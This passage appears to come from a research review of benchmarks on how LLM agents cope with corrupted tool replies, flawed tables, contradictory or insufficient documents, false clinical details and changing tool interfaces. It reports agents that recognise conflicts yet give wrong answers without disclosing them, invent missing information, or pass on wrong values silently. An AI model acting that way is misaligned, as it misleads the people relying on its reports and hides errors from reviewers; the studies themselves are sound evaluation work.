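Kraishan's six models came in pairs, one each from the Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen families. In each pair, one version reasons at length before it acts and the other does not. The reasoning versions noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often but were 10.4 points more likely to change what they did next. The two groups recovered about equally often. The difference in noticing was largest for Qwen, at 16.6 points, and too small to be reliable for DeepSeek. Three pairs are too few to show that reasoning makes models worse at noticing faults, but there is no sign here that it makes them better.

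*AgentNoiseBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar conclusion with a larger group of 24 models. Adding noise to users' instructions and tools' replies reduced the models' accuracy by an average of 20.8%. Models with strong reasoning were not consistently more robust. They often treated the noise as meaningful and based elaborate but wrong arguments on it.

Wang and colleagues had a language model write the noise, and they tuned its instructions to hurt the performance of OpenAI's o3 as much as possible while keeping the tasks solvable. The 20.8% is therefore not an estimate of what happens in ordinary use.

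Telling the agent to check its tool results did not help in Kraishan's experiment. In further runs, the two Claude Haiku 4.5 versions had an extra instruction to check briefly, after every tool call, whether the result was what they expected. They noticed 59.6% of silent corruption cases with this instruction and 60.6% without it.

This seems to contradict the calculator experiment, in which a warning helped a lot. Kraishan suggests that the task explains the difference. The calculator models had one result to judge, while these agents had to spot a bad value in the middle of a plan. The warning also helped GPT-4 very little, so warnings may mainly help models that would otherwise not check at all.

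Noticing a fault is also different from completing the task. Kraishan counted a run as recovered if it left the environment in the same state as a fault-free run by the same model. Models vary so much from run to run that even two fault-free runs matched only 63.3% of the time. Runs with silent corruption matched 60.4% of the time and runs with a timeout 59.6%, so neither fault had a clear effect. Only a missing tool clearly lowered the rate, to 39.9%.

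The silent corruption figure covers only changes the agent makes to the environment, so it can understate how often agents fail to catch wrong data. An agent that reads a wrong stock count and passes it on to a manager has changed nothing in the environment, so its run can still count as recovered.

Wang and colleagues likewise found that tools which failed to run hurt performance more than any other tool fault, reducing the average score to 0.31. Incomplete replies did less harm. An agent can notice immediately that a tool is broken and still have no other way to finish the job, but the failure is at least easy to see, so a person can step in.

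### Checking and adopting the right answer

An agent could catch wrong data by looking up the value again. Tao and Yin (2026), in *When Tools Silently Lie*, tested this with ToxicBench, a set of data-analysis tasks on small tables. Their software let each tool run correctly, then altered its reply but not the table. For example, an agent might ask which shop had the highest revenue. The table lists Store B, with $450,000, but the altered reply gives Store A, with the same amount. Because the amount is correct, the agent can't find the error by checking whether it is reasonable. The agent has to go back to the rows and see which shop the amount belongs to.

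Tao and Yin ran 118 tasks with a GPT model in three agent frameworks. With unaltered tool replies, the agents succeeded in 92–99% of tasks. With one altered reply, success fell by 26 to 39 percentage points. The alteration reached the agent in only 74–86% of runs, so these figures understate the effect on an agent that sees a wrong value.

An agent that gives a wrong answer may have accepted the tool's first reply without checking, checked and received more bad evidence, or found the right value and failed to use it. Counting how often an agent checks does not distinguish these cases, so Tao and Yin separately recorded whether the agent obtained fresh evidence and what final answer it gave.

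In one comparison, agents using Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded in 89% of tasks when one tool reply was altered. Running each task twice and keeping the second answer raised the success rate to 100%. The rate was only 90% when the second run received the first answer and was told to verify it, and 97% when both runs received a longer list of things to check.

Simple repetition worked because the software altered only one reply, so the second run received unaltered data. Its lead over explicit verification may not be real. People who scored a sample of 20 tasks by hand gave the verification method 100%, while the automatic scorer had given it 80%. Repetition took an average of 36 seconds per task, compared with 17 for a single run.

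In a more controlled test, Tao and Yin found that rechecking a wrong answer helped only when the agents got clean evidence. They took 24 questions about three public datasets and gave agents corrupted evidence that led to a wrong first answer every time. Some agents then started again from scratch, while others reviewed the earlier work, and each group made 48 attempts with each kind of evidence. With clean evidence, the agents that started again were right 48 times and those that reviewed were right 47 times. Neither group was right on any attempt with corrupted evidence.

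Tao and Yin also ran 1,572 trials in which any relevant reply could be wrong, including replies to the agent's checks. In 101 of them, the agent checked and still gave the wrong answer. In 78 of those, every relevant check had returned corrupted evidence. Each of the other 23 included at least one unaltered reply, but the scoring software could match only one of those replies to the correct answer. So in most of the 101 trials, the agent probably never received good evidence that it could have ignored.

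A purchasing agent that checks a price by rereading the same out-of-date table will not catch the error. It needs to check the price against a source that does not share the fault, such as the supplier's website or a recent invoice. Tao and Yin's 118 tasks did not test this kind of check, because every check went back to the same source tables.

### Whether the agent could have known

He, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue in *SSCBench* that an agent's use of a wrong value should count as a failure to heed evidence only if the agent had already seen something that contradicted the value. They injected faults into simulated retail and airline tasks, made sure that the agent could have found contrary evidence before using the wrong value, and recorded when it did. The experiment consisted of 1,191 runs with five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The figures below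 come from the main analysis, which uses one run per task and model.

Some agents used wrong data even when the same tool reply contradicted it. In one set of tasks, He and colleagues changed the return date of a round trip so that it conflicted with the outbound flight in the same reply. The agents used the wrong return date in all 149 runs. In another set, the reply gave the wrong payment type next to an identifier that revealed the right one, and the agents used the wrong type in 89 of 150 runs. These results are the best evidence that agents can miss a fault in the content even when they have all the information needed to find it.

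In a third set, the agent changed a flight booking and the tool reported success, but the booking had not changed. Agents relied on the false report in 101 of 141 runs:

| When the agent saw the unchanged booking | Runs |
| --- | --- |
| Before relying on the report | 17 |
| Afterwards | 27 |
| Never | 57 |

Agents disregarded evidence only in the 17 runs in the top row. In the other 84, the agent had not looked at the booking in time. When agents saw the unchanged booking afterwards, they abandoned the false claim in 26 of 27 runs, but by then they might already have told the customer that the flight was changed.

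Whether an agent reread the booking before relying on the report depended heavily on the model. GPT-5.6 Luna did so in all 29 of its runs and was misled once. DeepSeek V4 Pro never did so in its 30 runs and was misled every time.

Whether agents noticed wrong data also depended on the interface. When He et al. removed a cue that encouraged agents to reread the booking, the number that reread it fell from 61 to 18 out of 115, and the number misled rose from 76 to all 115. A small change to a tool may therefore achieve more than a general instruction to be careful, at least when the tool gives access to a record that shows what happened.

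This distinction affects how a company should respond to an error. A better model or a fixed rule might help a purchasing agent that ignores the date in a price table, but not an agent whose table has no date.

### How researchers measure noticing

Most of these studies infer what an agent noticed from what it wrote, so an agent that spots a bad value and silently works around it counts as having missed it. Replies can also be misclassified. In Kraishan's study, the language model that classified the replies agreed with a person in 86% of the 92 cases both classified.

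*Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) shows how much the scoring method can affect results. Gurram changed one input in an agent's first tool call to a wrong but valid value, such as Manchester instead of London, and compared the result with an unaltered run of the same task. Across 1,085 such pairs from seven models, the change raised the error rate from 52.4% to 74.5% when a program scored the runs by recomputing the correct answers. When a panel of three language models judged the same runs, the increase was only 2.5 percentage points.

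The panel did badly because its reference answers described the task ("Weather analysis for Mumbai") without giving the correct values. People who used the same references had similar trouble. Gurram examined 18 cases in which human judges disagreed with the program, and the evidence supported the program in 16 and the humans in none. Studies that use a language model to judge answers may therefore underestimate the harm from wrong data, especially if the judge does not know the right answer.

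Agents that rarely use their tools can also appear robust. In Gurram's tests, Gemini 2.0 Flash usually wrote a tool call and an invented answer together, so the call never ran. Its error rate was about 95% with or without the wrong input. These are old models in an unusual setup, but any test that measures only how far performance falls could be misleading in the same way.

The faults in these experiments may also differ from those in real systems. *Outcome Monitors* (2026) used faults copied from real production incidents. In about one in five traceable cases, the wrong value carried over into later steps, and about two-thirds of those cases still passed the test for completing the task. An automatic detector caught 25 of 30 faults in structured values such as numbers, but only 6 of 27 in ordinary-looking text. Software that checks replies can therefore miss the same kind of fault that agents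 miss.

Silent failures also occur without anyone injecting them. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026) describes them in ToolUniverse, an existing collection of scientific tools, and traces them to the whole chain connecting the agent to the underlying service. Repairing one tool may therefore not be enough. Neither study establishes how often an agent in ordinary use receives a wrong value.

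### Newer models

Many of the models above were small or already old when researchers tested them. *RITE* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested ten more recent ones, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K3. Its 167 test cases were based on nine workflows that a company uses for online shopping and live video sales. In each case, every model started from the same record of earlier steps, in which one value was correct, plausible but wrong, or replaced by an error. The tools then worked normally, so an agent could always get reliable evidence by repeating the relevant call.

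| | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Task success, correct value | 76.5% | 71.6% |
| Task success, visible error | 50.7% | 52.6% |
| Task success, wrong value | 40.3% | 36.3% |
| Noticed the visible error | 57.9% | 59.4% |
| Noticed the wrong value | 33.6% | 28.0% |

Claude Opus 4.8 was the best of the ten at noticing wrong values, and the others noticed between 20.8% and 28.0%. These rates are lower than Kraishan's partly because Zhang and colleagues counted an agent as noticing only if it identified the problem and acted on it. They also screened the wrong values for plausibility, while some of Kraishan's were impossible. Newer models are therefore not necessarily worse, but the best of them still missed most wrong values of this kind.

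Wrong categories were the hardest to spot. In one example, the tool lists a user's interest as "blockchain", although the user mainly watches local football videos, one of which mentions digital tokens for fans. The label is normal and looks odd only when compared with what the user watches. The models noticed 10–12% of errors like this, compared with 34% of numbers in the wrong range.

Agents that noticed a wrong value often still failed the task. They completed 65.5% of tasks when they repeated the call that had produced the value, and 38.7% when they did not. In some of the remaining failures, agents retrieved usable evidence but then replaced it with a rule of their own or added claims that it did not support.

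Zhang and colleagues also tried adding a step in which the model assesses whether each result is trustworthy before using it. Unlike the single line in Kraishan's instructions, this step made all three models they tested detect more errors and repeat more calls. GLM-5.2 repeated the relevant call more than three times as often with it. But task success improved only modestly, and not at all for Claude Opus 4.8.

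OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models, which may do better. But Zhang and colleagues did not test out-of-date values, a common defect, because an agent cannot recognise one without a date or an earlier value to compare it with, and their agents had neither.

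## What happens when the source tables and documents are themselves flawed?

Repeating a tool call seldom helps when the error is in the stored data. The agent has to use other evidence to find the error, then correct the value, leave it out or ask someone who knows the correct one. Agents are much less reliable when working with flawed data than when doing the same work with clean data.

### Tables with planted errors

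Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *RADAR*, tested whether language models notice and handle errors in tables. Data scientists chose 27 public tables from fields such as health, education and business, cleaned them where necessary, and wrote 53 questions about them. Other experts wrote 260 small programs, each of which adds one kind of error to the table for one question. Each error affects at most 10% of rows and causes any calculation that ignores it to fail or give a wrong answer. Varying the size of the tables produced 2,980 test cases.

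One of their examples asks for the average fare per mile of three taxi rides, which covered 5.3, 8.2 and 7.0 miles and cost $18.50, $25.00 and $28.75. The total fare divided by the total distance is $72.25 / 20.5, or $3.52 per mile. The table below adds one error at a time, using illustrative values.

| Kind of error | Change to the table | Answer if the model ignores it | Correct answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
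| Missing value | Second distance is blank | $5.87 | $3.84 |
| Bad value | Third fare is −1.00 | $2.07 | $3.22 |
| Outlier | Third fare is 10,000 | $489.93 | $3.22 |
| Inconsistent format | First fare includes a dollar sign | Usually an error message | $3.52 |
| Contradiction | Third distance is 70 miles | $0.87 | $3.22 |

The correct answer leaves out the affected ride in every case except the formatting error, which is also the only error likely to stop the calculation. Standard data software skips blank cells when it adds up a column, so it counts the second ride's fare but not its miles, and the resulting $5.87 per mile looks reasonable. The contradiction is harder to spot because a taxi can travel 70 miles. The model has to notice that this ride took only 50 minutes and cost only $28.75.

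Gu and colleagues compared nine models on 313 cases, with and without a tool for running Python code. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for four of the models when they could run code.

| Table | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Pro | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-4.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean | 100 | 84.9 | 84.9 | 98.1 |
| Outliers | 83.3 | 64.6 | 64.6 | 60.4 |
| Inconsistent formats | 79.2 | 73.6 | 64.2 | 73.6 |
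| Bad values | 54.7 | 54.7 | 47.2 | 41.5 |
| Missing values | 50.9 | 73.6 | 39.6 | 37.7 |
| Contradictions | 41.1 | 44.6 | 48.2 | 30.4 |

Every model had instructions to watch for all five kinds of error, so a lack of warning did not cause their failures. They might do worse without those instructions.

Bad values caused many wrong answers, even though they include obvious placeholders such as 9999. When Gu and colleagues read what the models had done, they found that models with code often applied a general routine, such as deleting every row with a blank, without working out what was wrong. That works if the row is beyond repair, but not if the table contains the information needed to restore the value, such as a person's height and weight when the body mass index is missing. With code, o4-mini was right in 67.6% of cases where it had to drop rows and 44.8% of cases where it had to work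 out a value from other cells. For DeepSeek-R1, the figures were 66.7% and 31.4%.

Running code did solve the separate problem of table size. In a subset of ten tasks, the accuracy of models without code fell as tables grew, and was close to zero at 16,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read). These models tended to go through the table row by row. With code, table size made little difference. Good performance on a large clean table is therefore weak evidence that an agent can handle a flawed one.

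### Finding an error and fixing it

In *Understanding Errors in LLM-Based Question Answering over Imperfect Tables*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) gave the same 313 cases to five other models, most of them newer. With code, the best two were DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which scored 59.7%, and GPT-5 Mini, which scored 56.9%. For the same mix of clean and altered tables, o4-mini's results in the original study work out to about 68%. Several of the five models are small or inexpensive, so the strongest models of late 2026 may do much better.

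The researchers also tested whether it helps to tell a model exactly where the errors are. People checked 154 altered tables and recorded the relevant errors and how to deal with them. Each model then answered questions about the original table, a version with the wrong cells marked, and a version with the errors already repaired. These are the percentages of correct answers with code:

| Model | Original | Errors marked | Errors repaired |
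| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen Plus | 46.8 | 56.5 | 98.1 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 25.3 | 33.8 | 92.9 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 47.4 | 58.4 | 97.4 |

Marking the errors raised accuracy by only 8 to 11 points, a gain that could be due to chance, while repairing them raised it by 50 points or more. For these models, deciding what to do about an error was harder than knowing where it was. A purchasing agent warned that a supplier's price is wrong, for example, still has to decide whether to use last month's price, leave the supplier out or ask someone.

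Whether models found the errors depended partly on the order of the rows, which had no bearing on the answer. Without code, GPT-5 Mini found every relevant bad row in 60.6% of tests when those rows were near the bottom of the table and 43.9% when they were near the top. All three models also did worse when the bad rows were far apart. An agent might therefore miss an error it had caught before because someone had sorted the table differently. With code, both effects were smaller and may be due to chance.

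Inspecting each table several times helped Qwen Plus find bad rows, but it also produced false alarms. With five inspections per table, the model found all the relevant bad rows in 58.9% of tables when the rows stayed in the same order, and in 78.7% when they were randomly reshuffled each time. With shuffling, it also flagged at least one row in 10 of the 13 tables that had no relevant errors, though 13 tables are too few to estimate the false-alarm rate reliably.

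An agent often has to prepare a messy file before it can analyse it. *AgentGym2* (Xi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this in 57 of its 437 tasks, which covered data analysis. Averaged over three attempts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in 39.8% of these tasks and GPT-5 in 39.2%. Both models are more than a year old. More attempts failed while preparing the data, which includes checking it and repairing missing values, than in the later analysis.

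In one failed task, the agent had to clean a table of the number of doctors in each country. The instructions said that the original analysis had left out some countries because their figures were missing or could not be worked out. The agent deleted every row with a missing figure without examining the whole dataset, and one of the resulting tables had no rows. According to Xi and colleagues, the agent failed because it explored the data too little and so misread the instructions.

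Agents also did worse when the user's request contained errors. People often misremember details of what they are looking for, so Xi and colleagues added false details to otherwise correct search requests. This reduced GPT-5's success rate by 7.4 percentage points and Claude Sonnet 4.5's by 6.4.

### Missing, irrelevant and incorrect information

In *AgentPerturb*, Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) compared how different kinds of flawed input affect ten models, including several from 2026. They used 25 tasks from APEX-Agents, a test based on work in banking, consulting and law, and 25 from Toolathlon, in which agents use ordinary software applications. They made 12 altered versions of each task, each of which removed something, added something irrelevant or introduced an error in one of four places: the user's request, the written procedures, the information carried over from earlier work, or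 the description of the tools.

The average score fell by 21.8% on APEX-Agents and 26.4% on Toolathlon. Scores on clean tasks were a poor guide to the size of the fall:

| Model | APEX-Agents, clean | APEX-Agents, altered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 88.0 | 47.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 85.5 | 80.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 81.0 | 68.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 40.0 | 39.0 |

More capable models tended to lose less, but the relationship was weak and could be chance with only ten models.

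The most harmful kind of alteration differed between the two tests. On Toolathlon, removing information from the user's request did far more damage than any other alteration. The agent could still succeed by asking a simulated user for the missing information. These failures therefore fit the earlier evidence that agents seldom ask. On APEX-Agents, several alterations did similar damage, with incorrect procedures slightly worse than the rest. A company whose agents follow written policies may therefore need to keep those policies up to date as carefully as its tables.

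Xu and colleagues also read 30 runs in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed an altered task after it had completed the clean version. In 27 of them, the agent never mentioned a possible problem. It briefly expressed doubt in two runs. In the remaining run it clearly identified a problem, but then stopped without asking the user or checking the source again. The most common mistake, in 13 runs, was to accept a wrong value and carry it through to the final output.

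This sample contains only failures by one model, the one with the largest drop on APEX-Agents. It excludes runs in which the model noticed the problem and recovered, so the figure of 27 out of 30 is not an estimate of how often agents overlook flawed inputs. The figure does suggest that when this model fails, what it writes will rarely alert a reviewer.

Silent errors are common in data analysis more generally. *Fail Loudly* (2026) looked at analyses that agents delivered on three existing tests. A silent error appeared in 41.8% of the substantive results from an established agent design and in 28.1% of those from a new design that checks the data as it works. The errors included selecting the wrong data and calculating incorrectly, so flawed sources were only one possible cause.

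### Documents that disagree

Documents can be wrong in ways that a table cannot, because two well-written passages may contradict each other. Sun, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) studied how agents handle such conflicts in *Accurate but Not Humble*. In one part of the experiment, agents read two passages and answered factual questions. Every agent with results scored more than 30 points lower when the passages contradicted each other than when the passages agreed. An agent running GPT-5, for example, fell from 58.4% to 3.2%.

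The other part used long research tasks. The researchers selected questions on which a model was confident of a wrong answer, so that accurate search results would contradict it. They then measured whether the agent recognised a specific conflict while it worked and, when its final answer was wrong, whether that answer mentioned a conflict. They call mentioning a conflict in this way escalation, but it is closer to disclosure because the agent still gives an answer.

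The gap between recognising conflicts and mentioning them was clearest when Claude Code, an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6, worked on BrowseComp, a set of difficult web searches. It scored 90.0 out of 100 for recognising conflicts, on a measure that penalises both missed conflicts and false reports, but none of its roughly 50 wrong answers mentioned a conflict. On the other two sets of tasks it scored only 22.0 and 33.7 for recognition, so it often failed to notice conflicts as well.

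In runs that ended with a wrong answer, the correct answer most often first appeared during the first tenth of the run. Sun and colleagues interpret this to mean that the agents encountered the conflict early but didn't follow up on it enough. The timing is weaker evidence than the recognition scores, because an agent can mention the correct answer without recognising that it conflicts with another one.

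The agents could disclose conflicts when told to. The researchers added a paragraph to the instructions that asked agents to consider other conclusions, name any disagreement and report remaining uncertainty. On MoNaCo, a set of questions that require many documents, the results changed as follows:

| Agent | Wrong answers that disclosed a conflict | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 1.6% → 60.7% | 30.1% → 23.2% |
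| Claude Code | 13.9% → 60.8% | 8.3% → 3.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 16.7% → 44.9% | 26.9% → 25.9% |

The trade-off was common but not universal. Claude Code's accuracy on BrowseComp hardly changed, although it still disclosed conflicts in only 3.9% of its wrong answers there. A general remark such as "please verify" did not count as disclosure. That strict standard seems reasonable for oversight, since a reviewer can act on "the contract gives 20 days and the website gives five" but learns little from a standard warning.

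### Documents that lack the answer

A document can also be accurate and relevant but leave out the fact the agent needs. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) studied this in retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds documents and gives them to a model along with the question. It defines documents as sufficient if they contain enough information for a plausible, definite answer. In one standard set of test questions, 55.4% came with insufficient documents.

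Models declined to answer less often when they were given documents. Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate fell from 100% to 18.6%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 84.1% to 52%. Some of this drop is desirable, because the documents often held the answer. But all the models frequently gave wrong answers when the documents were insufficient. Joren and colleagues suggest that having any context at all may make a model more confident.

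Refusing whenever the documents are insufficient would also have a downside, because the models answered 35–62% of such questions correctly, sometimes by combining part of the evidence with their general knowledge and sometimes by a lucky guess. General knowledge is less likely to help with a company's own records. For example, if a contract omits a supplier's minimum order, a purchasing agent has no good way to infer it.

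A document that gives a wrong answer still meets the definition of sufficient context. An automatic test for sufficiency can therefore detect that a contract omits the minimum order, but not that it states the wrong one.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 questions that a model should not answer definitively. One example gives a drug's dose per kilogram and asks how much to give a dog, but leaves out the dog's weight. Larger models were hardly better at declining to answer than smaller ones. On a set of medical questions, the models almost never declined when they should have.

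Training models to reason at length made the problem worse. Two reasoning models declined to answer 24% less often on average than comparable models without that training, even in mathematics and science. They often invented the missing information and gave a definite answer even after expressing uncertainty in their reasoning. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise found that reasoning models have some internal representation of whether a problem is solvable but often don't decline to answer when it isn't.

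These models are now old, and they declined more often when given instructions written by Kirichenko and colleagues. But GPT-5 seldom declined in the medical test described earlier, so the problem continued beyond that generation.

### False details in health records

Errors in clinical text can be hard to detect because they may be plausible. A simple range check can catch a resting heart rate of 220 beats per minute, which is implausible for an adult, but it may not catch a false diagnosis or test result in a discharge note.

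Researchers have tested how models handle flawed inputs by adding invented details to simulated cases that physicians had checked. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* (2026), a review, reports that models often elaborated on the invented details, and that a warning in the instructions reduced this but did not stop it. Elaborating on an error is worse for a human reviewer than repeating it, because the model adds reasoning that appears to support the error.

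A larger study by Omar and colleagues tested 20 models on 3.4 million prompts, using real discharge notes, health myths from social media and 300 scenarios approved by clinicians. *Multilayered Epistemic Disruption in AI-Driven Health Misinformation* (2026) reports that the models' safeguards could not reliably separate true claims from invented ones written in familiar clinical language. A record's style is therefore poor evidence of its accuracy, although models and hurried readers may rely on it.

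Researchers planted these details, so the studies do not show how often real records mislead an agent. An accidental error, such as a diagnosis copied into the wrong patient's file, would give a model much the same input.

### Hedging, refusal and confident error

Whether an agent hedges, refuses or makes a confident error seems to depend less on the kind of defect than on how much material still looks usable. The table gives the most likely response in each situation, assuming the agent has no special instructions.

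| What is wrong | Most likely response |
| --- | --- |
| No documents at all | Refusal, at least in some older models |
| A format that software cannot read | An error message, often followed by a successful repair |
| Relevant documents without the answer | A definite answer, which is sometimes right |
| Sources that contradict each other | A confident error, or a hedge if the instructions ask for one |
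| Blank cells among many complete ones | A confident error if the software skips them |
| Contradictory columns or a plausible false detail | A confident error |

The rows about tables are partly inference, because RADAR scores only the final answer and counts a refusal, a hedge and a confident mistake all as wrong. Xu and colleagues read 30 runs and found that the agent gave up in only one, which suggests that refusal is rare.

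A caveat in an agent's answer may not protect a company when the agent also acts on that answer. If a purchasing agent mentions conflicting delivery terms only after placing the order, it is too late to resolve them before the purchase.

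## What do schema drift and standardisation do to an agent's reliability?

Accurate data can still mislead an agent if their structure changes. Schema drift tends to cause escalations when the agent's calls stop working, and silent errors when the calls still work but return something different. Clear names and shared definitions prevent many errors, as long as someone keeps them up to date.

### Three changes to a purchasing system

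A supplier could change the price table and the ordering tool that the purchasing agent uses in any of these ways:

- The ordering tool's "quantity" field becomes "order_qty". The agent sends "quantity", and the tool rejects the order.
- The "price" column becomes "list_price", and a new "net_price" column holds the discounted price that the company actually pays. The agent reads "list_price" and works out the wrong quantity.
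- The "price" column keeps its name, but it now gives the price of a box of ten instead of a single piece.

The rejected order produces an error message because the tool compares each call with its schema. Kraishan found that agents usually notice such errors, so the agent will either correct the field name or hand the order to a person. Nothing checks the two price changes in this way. The column exists and contains a normal price, so the agent stays confident and places the order.

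The interface's design can change this outcome. If the ordering tool ignores fields it doesn't recognise and defaults to a quantity of one when none is given, the renamed field also causes a silent error, and the company receives a single seal. But if the price column is named "price_per_piece", the supplier will probably rename it when the unit changes, and any program that looks up the old name will get an error.

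A conventional program stops when a column it needs disappears, which protects against using the wrong data. An agent can weaken that protection by reading the new list of columns and choosing the closest match. This saves work if only the name has changed, but it causes a silent error if the meaning has changed too.

### How agents' tools change

In *MCPEvol-Bench*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly real tools change. Every week for three months, they tested 1,869 online servers that offer tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting language models to other software. The share that worked fell from 72.7% to 52.0% over that period.

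The researchers also compared successive versions of 515 servers. By the latest version, developers had modified 32.5% of the original tools and removed another 22.1%. Rewritten descriptions, new tools and new optional fields were among the most common changes, and none of these normally makes an existing call fail. The figures cover public servers for a young technology, so they may not apply to a company's own databases.

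To measure the effect on agents, Liu and colleagues had a language model write 201 tasks for 123 servers with 1,272 tools. Claude Opus 4.5 then rewrote the servers' code over five rounds, choosing from 11 kinds of change. Four kinds add, replace, remove or reorganise whole tools, four alter a tool's fields, and three alter only the descriptions. The changes were meant to preserve what the servers could already do.

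Twelve models attempted the tasks on the original servers and on two altered versions, and another language model scored how well they completed them, from 1 to 10. These are the results for six of the models:

| Model | Original | After three rounds | After five rounds | Overall change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 7.23 | 6.74 | 6.24 | −13.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.22 | 6.61 | 6.18 | −14.4% |
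| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.15 | 6.93 | 6.77 | −5.3% |
| GPT-4o | 5.24 | 5.03 | 4.43 | −15.5% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 5.05 | 5.19 | 5.16 | +2.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 3.38 | 3.21 | 3.41 | +0.9% |

The top three models scored almost the same on the original servers, but Claude Opus 4.6's score fell much less than the other two models' scores when the tools changed. A company that compared the models only on unchanged tools would not have seen this difference.

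Across the three leading models, planning and reasoning errors each rose by about 35%, while invalid calls and wrong tool choices did not increase significantly. Most of the damage therefore came from poor planning and reasoning around valid tool calls.

In one task, the agent had to find morning trains from Beijing to Shanghai. With the original tool, it searched by city name, found trains from every station and got full marks. The new description mentioned that another tool could look up station codes. The agent looked up the codes, searched only one station in each city, and scored 5. No call failed, and a traveller seeing the shorter list would have no reason to suspect that trains were missing.

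Adding a tool lowered the score the most, by 0.96 points on average, compared with 0.81 for rewriting a tool's description and 0.13 for removing a tool. These figures are rough because Liu and colleagues divided the effect equally among the changes when a server had undergone several.

The results may also overstate the harm that change does, because Liu and colleagues wrote the tasks for the original servers and kept only those that an agent could complete there. This favoured the original versions. The agents weren't relying on outdated knowledge, since they read the current tool descriptions at the start of each task. In a separate test on 50 real servers, GPT-5.4 scored 7.56 on the current versions and 6.63 on older ones, perhaps because the older versions had fewer functions, or because tasks tend to suit the version they were written for.

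An agent that remembers earlier work can also rely on outdated knowledge. In *The World Won't Stay Still*, Li, Xie and colleagues (2026) built successive versions of a simulated online shop and an airline booking system. Memory methods designed for unchanging systems often reduced tool calls, but the agents completed fewer tasks. By contrast, adding memory raised GPT-5.4's score on the most altered MCP servers from 6.24 to 6.71. Memory may help only when it describes the current version of a system, or when the agent checks it before relying on it.

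### Renamed fields and extra tools

Renaming a field does little harm when the agent can see the new name. Chattopadhyay, Halder and Roy (2026) tested this in *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift* with Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model. The model had to make the right tool call in 300 conversations, before and after changes to the tools' interfaces that didn't affect what the tools did.

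| Change | Correct before | Correct after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Old field names left in the description's examples | 76.0% | 74.7% |
| Renamed or reordered fields | 76.7% | 76.0% |
| One extra tool with a similar description | 75.7% | 71.0% |
| All three | 76.3% | 71.3% |

The drop for renamed fields is only two conversations out of 300, so it could be chance. The extra tool caused a larger drop, but each conversation originally had only one tool, so adding another gave the model its first opportunity to choose the wrong one. The drop might be smaller for an agent that already has 30 tools.

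Software could detect most of the new failures. When all three changes applied, the model failed in 22 conversations that it had previously got right, and in 20 of them its call was detectably invalid or incomplete. In a second set of 200 tasks, with more severe changes, this was true of all 45 new failures. The detectable share is lower when the count includes tasks that the model failed both before and after the changes. Of all its wrong answers on the altered tools, 22 of 85 in the first set and 11 of 84 in the second were valid calls with the wrong content.

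Chattopadhyay and colleagues also tried telling the model exactly what was wrong with an invalid call and asking it to correct the call. This raised accuracy from 71.7% to 81.3% in the first set and from 58.0% to 80.5% in the second. Having the model simply try again raised accuracy to only 72.7% and 61.0%. About a third of the improvement from the feedback came from fixing mistakes the model had made even before the tools changed.

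The repairs worked much less well for Llama 4 Scout, which often failed to name a tool at all. They fixed only one of its 11 new failures. The changes lowered GPT-4o-mini's accuracy by only 2.5 points, so it needed less help. Stronger models had large losses in MCPEvol-Bench, but its tasks required several tools and more than four calls on average, which may explain the difference. A model can handle a renamed field in one call and still plan worse when given a new description.

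Chattopadhyay and colleagues invented the changes themselves. When they compared these changes with 11 entries in the change logs of the software companies Notion and Stripe, they found that nine were similar. However, they deliberately excluded changes of meaning, so their finding that most failures are detectable doesn't apply to a price that switches from per piece to per box.

### Changes that leave every call working

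An application programming interface (API) is the set of functions that software offers to other programs. When an API changes, programs that use it may need repairs, and language models increasingly write these repairs. In *Accepted but Wrong*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied repairs written by language models after 60 documented changes to the programming languages Python and JavaScript (through Node.js) and the database SQLite.

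Some of these changes made a program stop with an error, while others changed its results without raising an error. For example, Python's function for adding up numbers became more accurate, so new totals no longer exactly matched those already stored in a ledger. This causes a fault only when a program compares the two.

Chen and colleagues measured how many wrong repairs would pass a pre-release check. One version of the check ran the repaired program only on typical inputs. The other added one unusual input, which the researchers chose after reading the release note (the developer's description of the change). In the main experiment, repairs consisted of ready-made pieces of code, so the researchers could test every combination. The table shows the share of wrong repairs that passed.

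| Effect of the original change | Typical inputs | With one unusual input |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Silent change in results | 57.1% | 8.0% |
| Error message | 29.7% | 5.3% |
| All 52 tasks | 41.0% | 6.5% |

The unusual input didn't make the check reject more correct repairs. It helped because a change often affects only certain cases, which typical inputs miss. If a supplier starts using a different unit only for orders above 500 pieces, a test order of 50 will pass.

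The check worked less well on mistakes made by the strongest model, GPT-5.6 Luna. When models wrote whole programs instead of choosing pieces of code, the unusual input cut the share of wrong programs that passed from 51.7% to 11.4% for gpt-oss-20b, but only from 71.3% to 48.1% for Luna. Of the programs that ran, 23 of Luna's 199 were wrong, compared with 43 of gpt-oss-20b's 137. Luna's mistakes seem to have been harder to catch, although 23 programs are too few to be sure.

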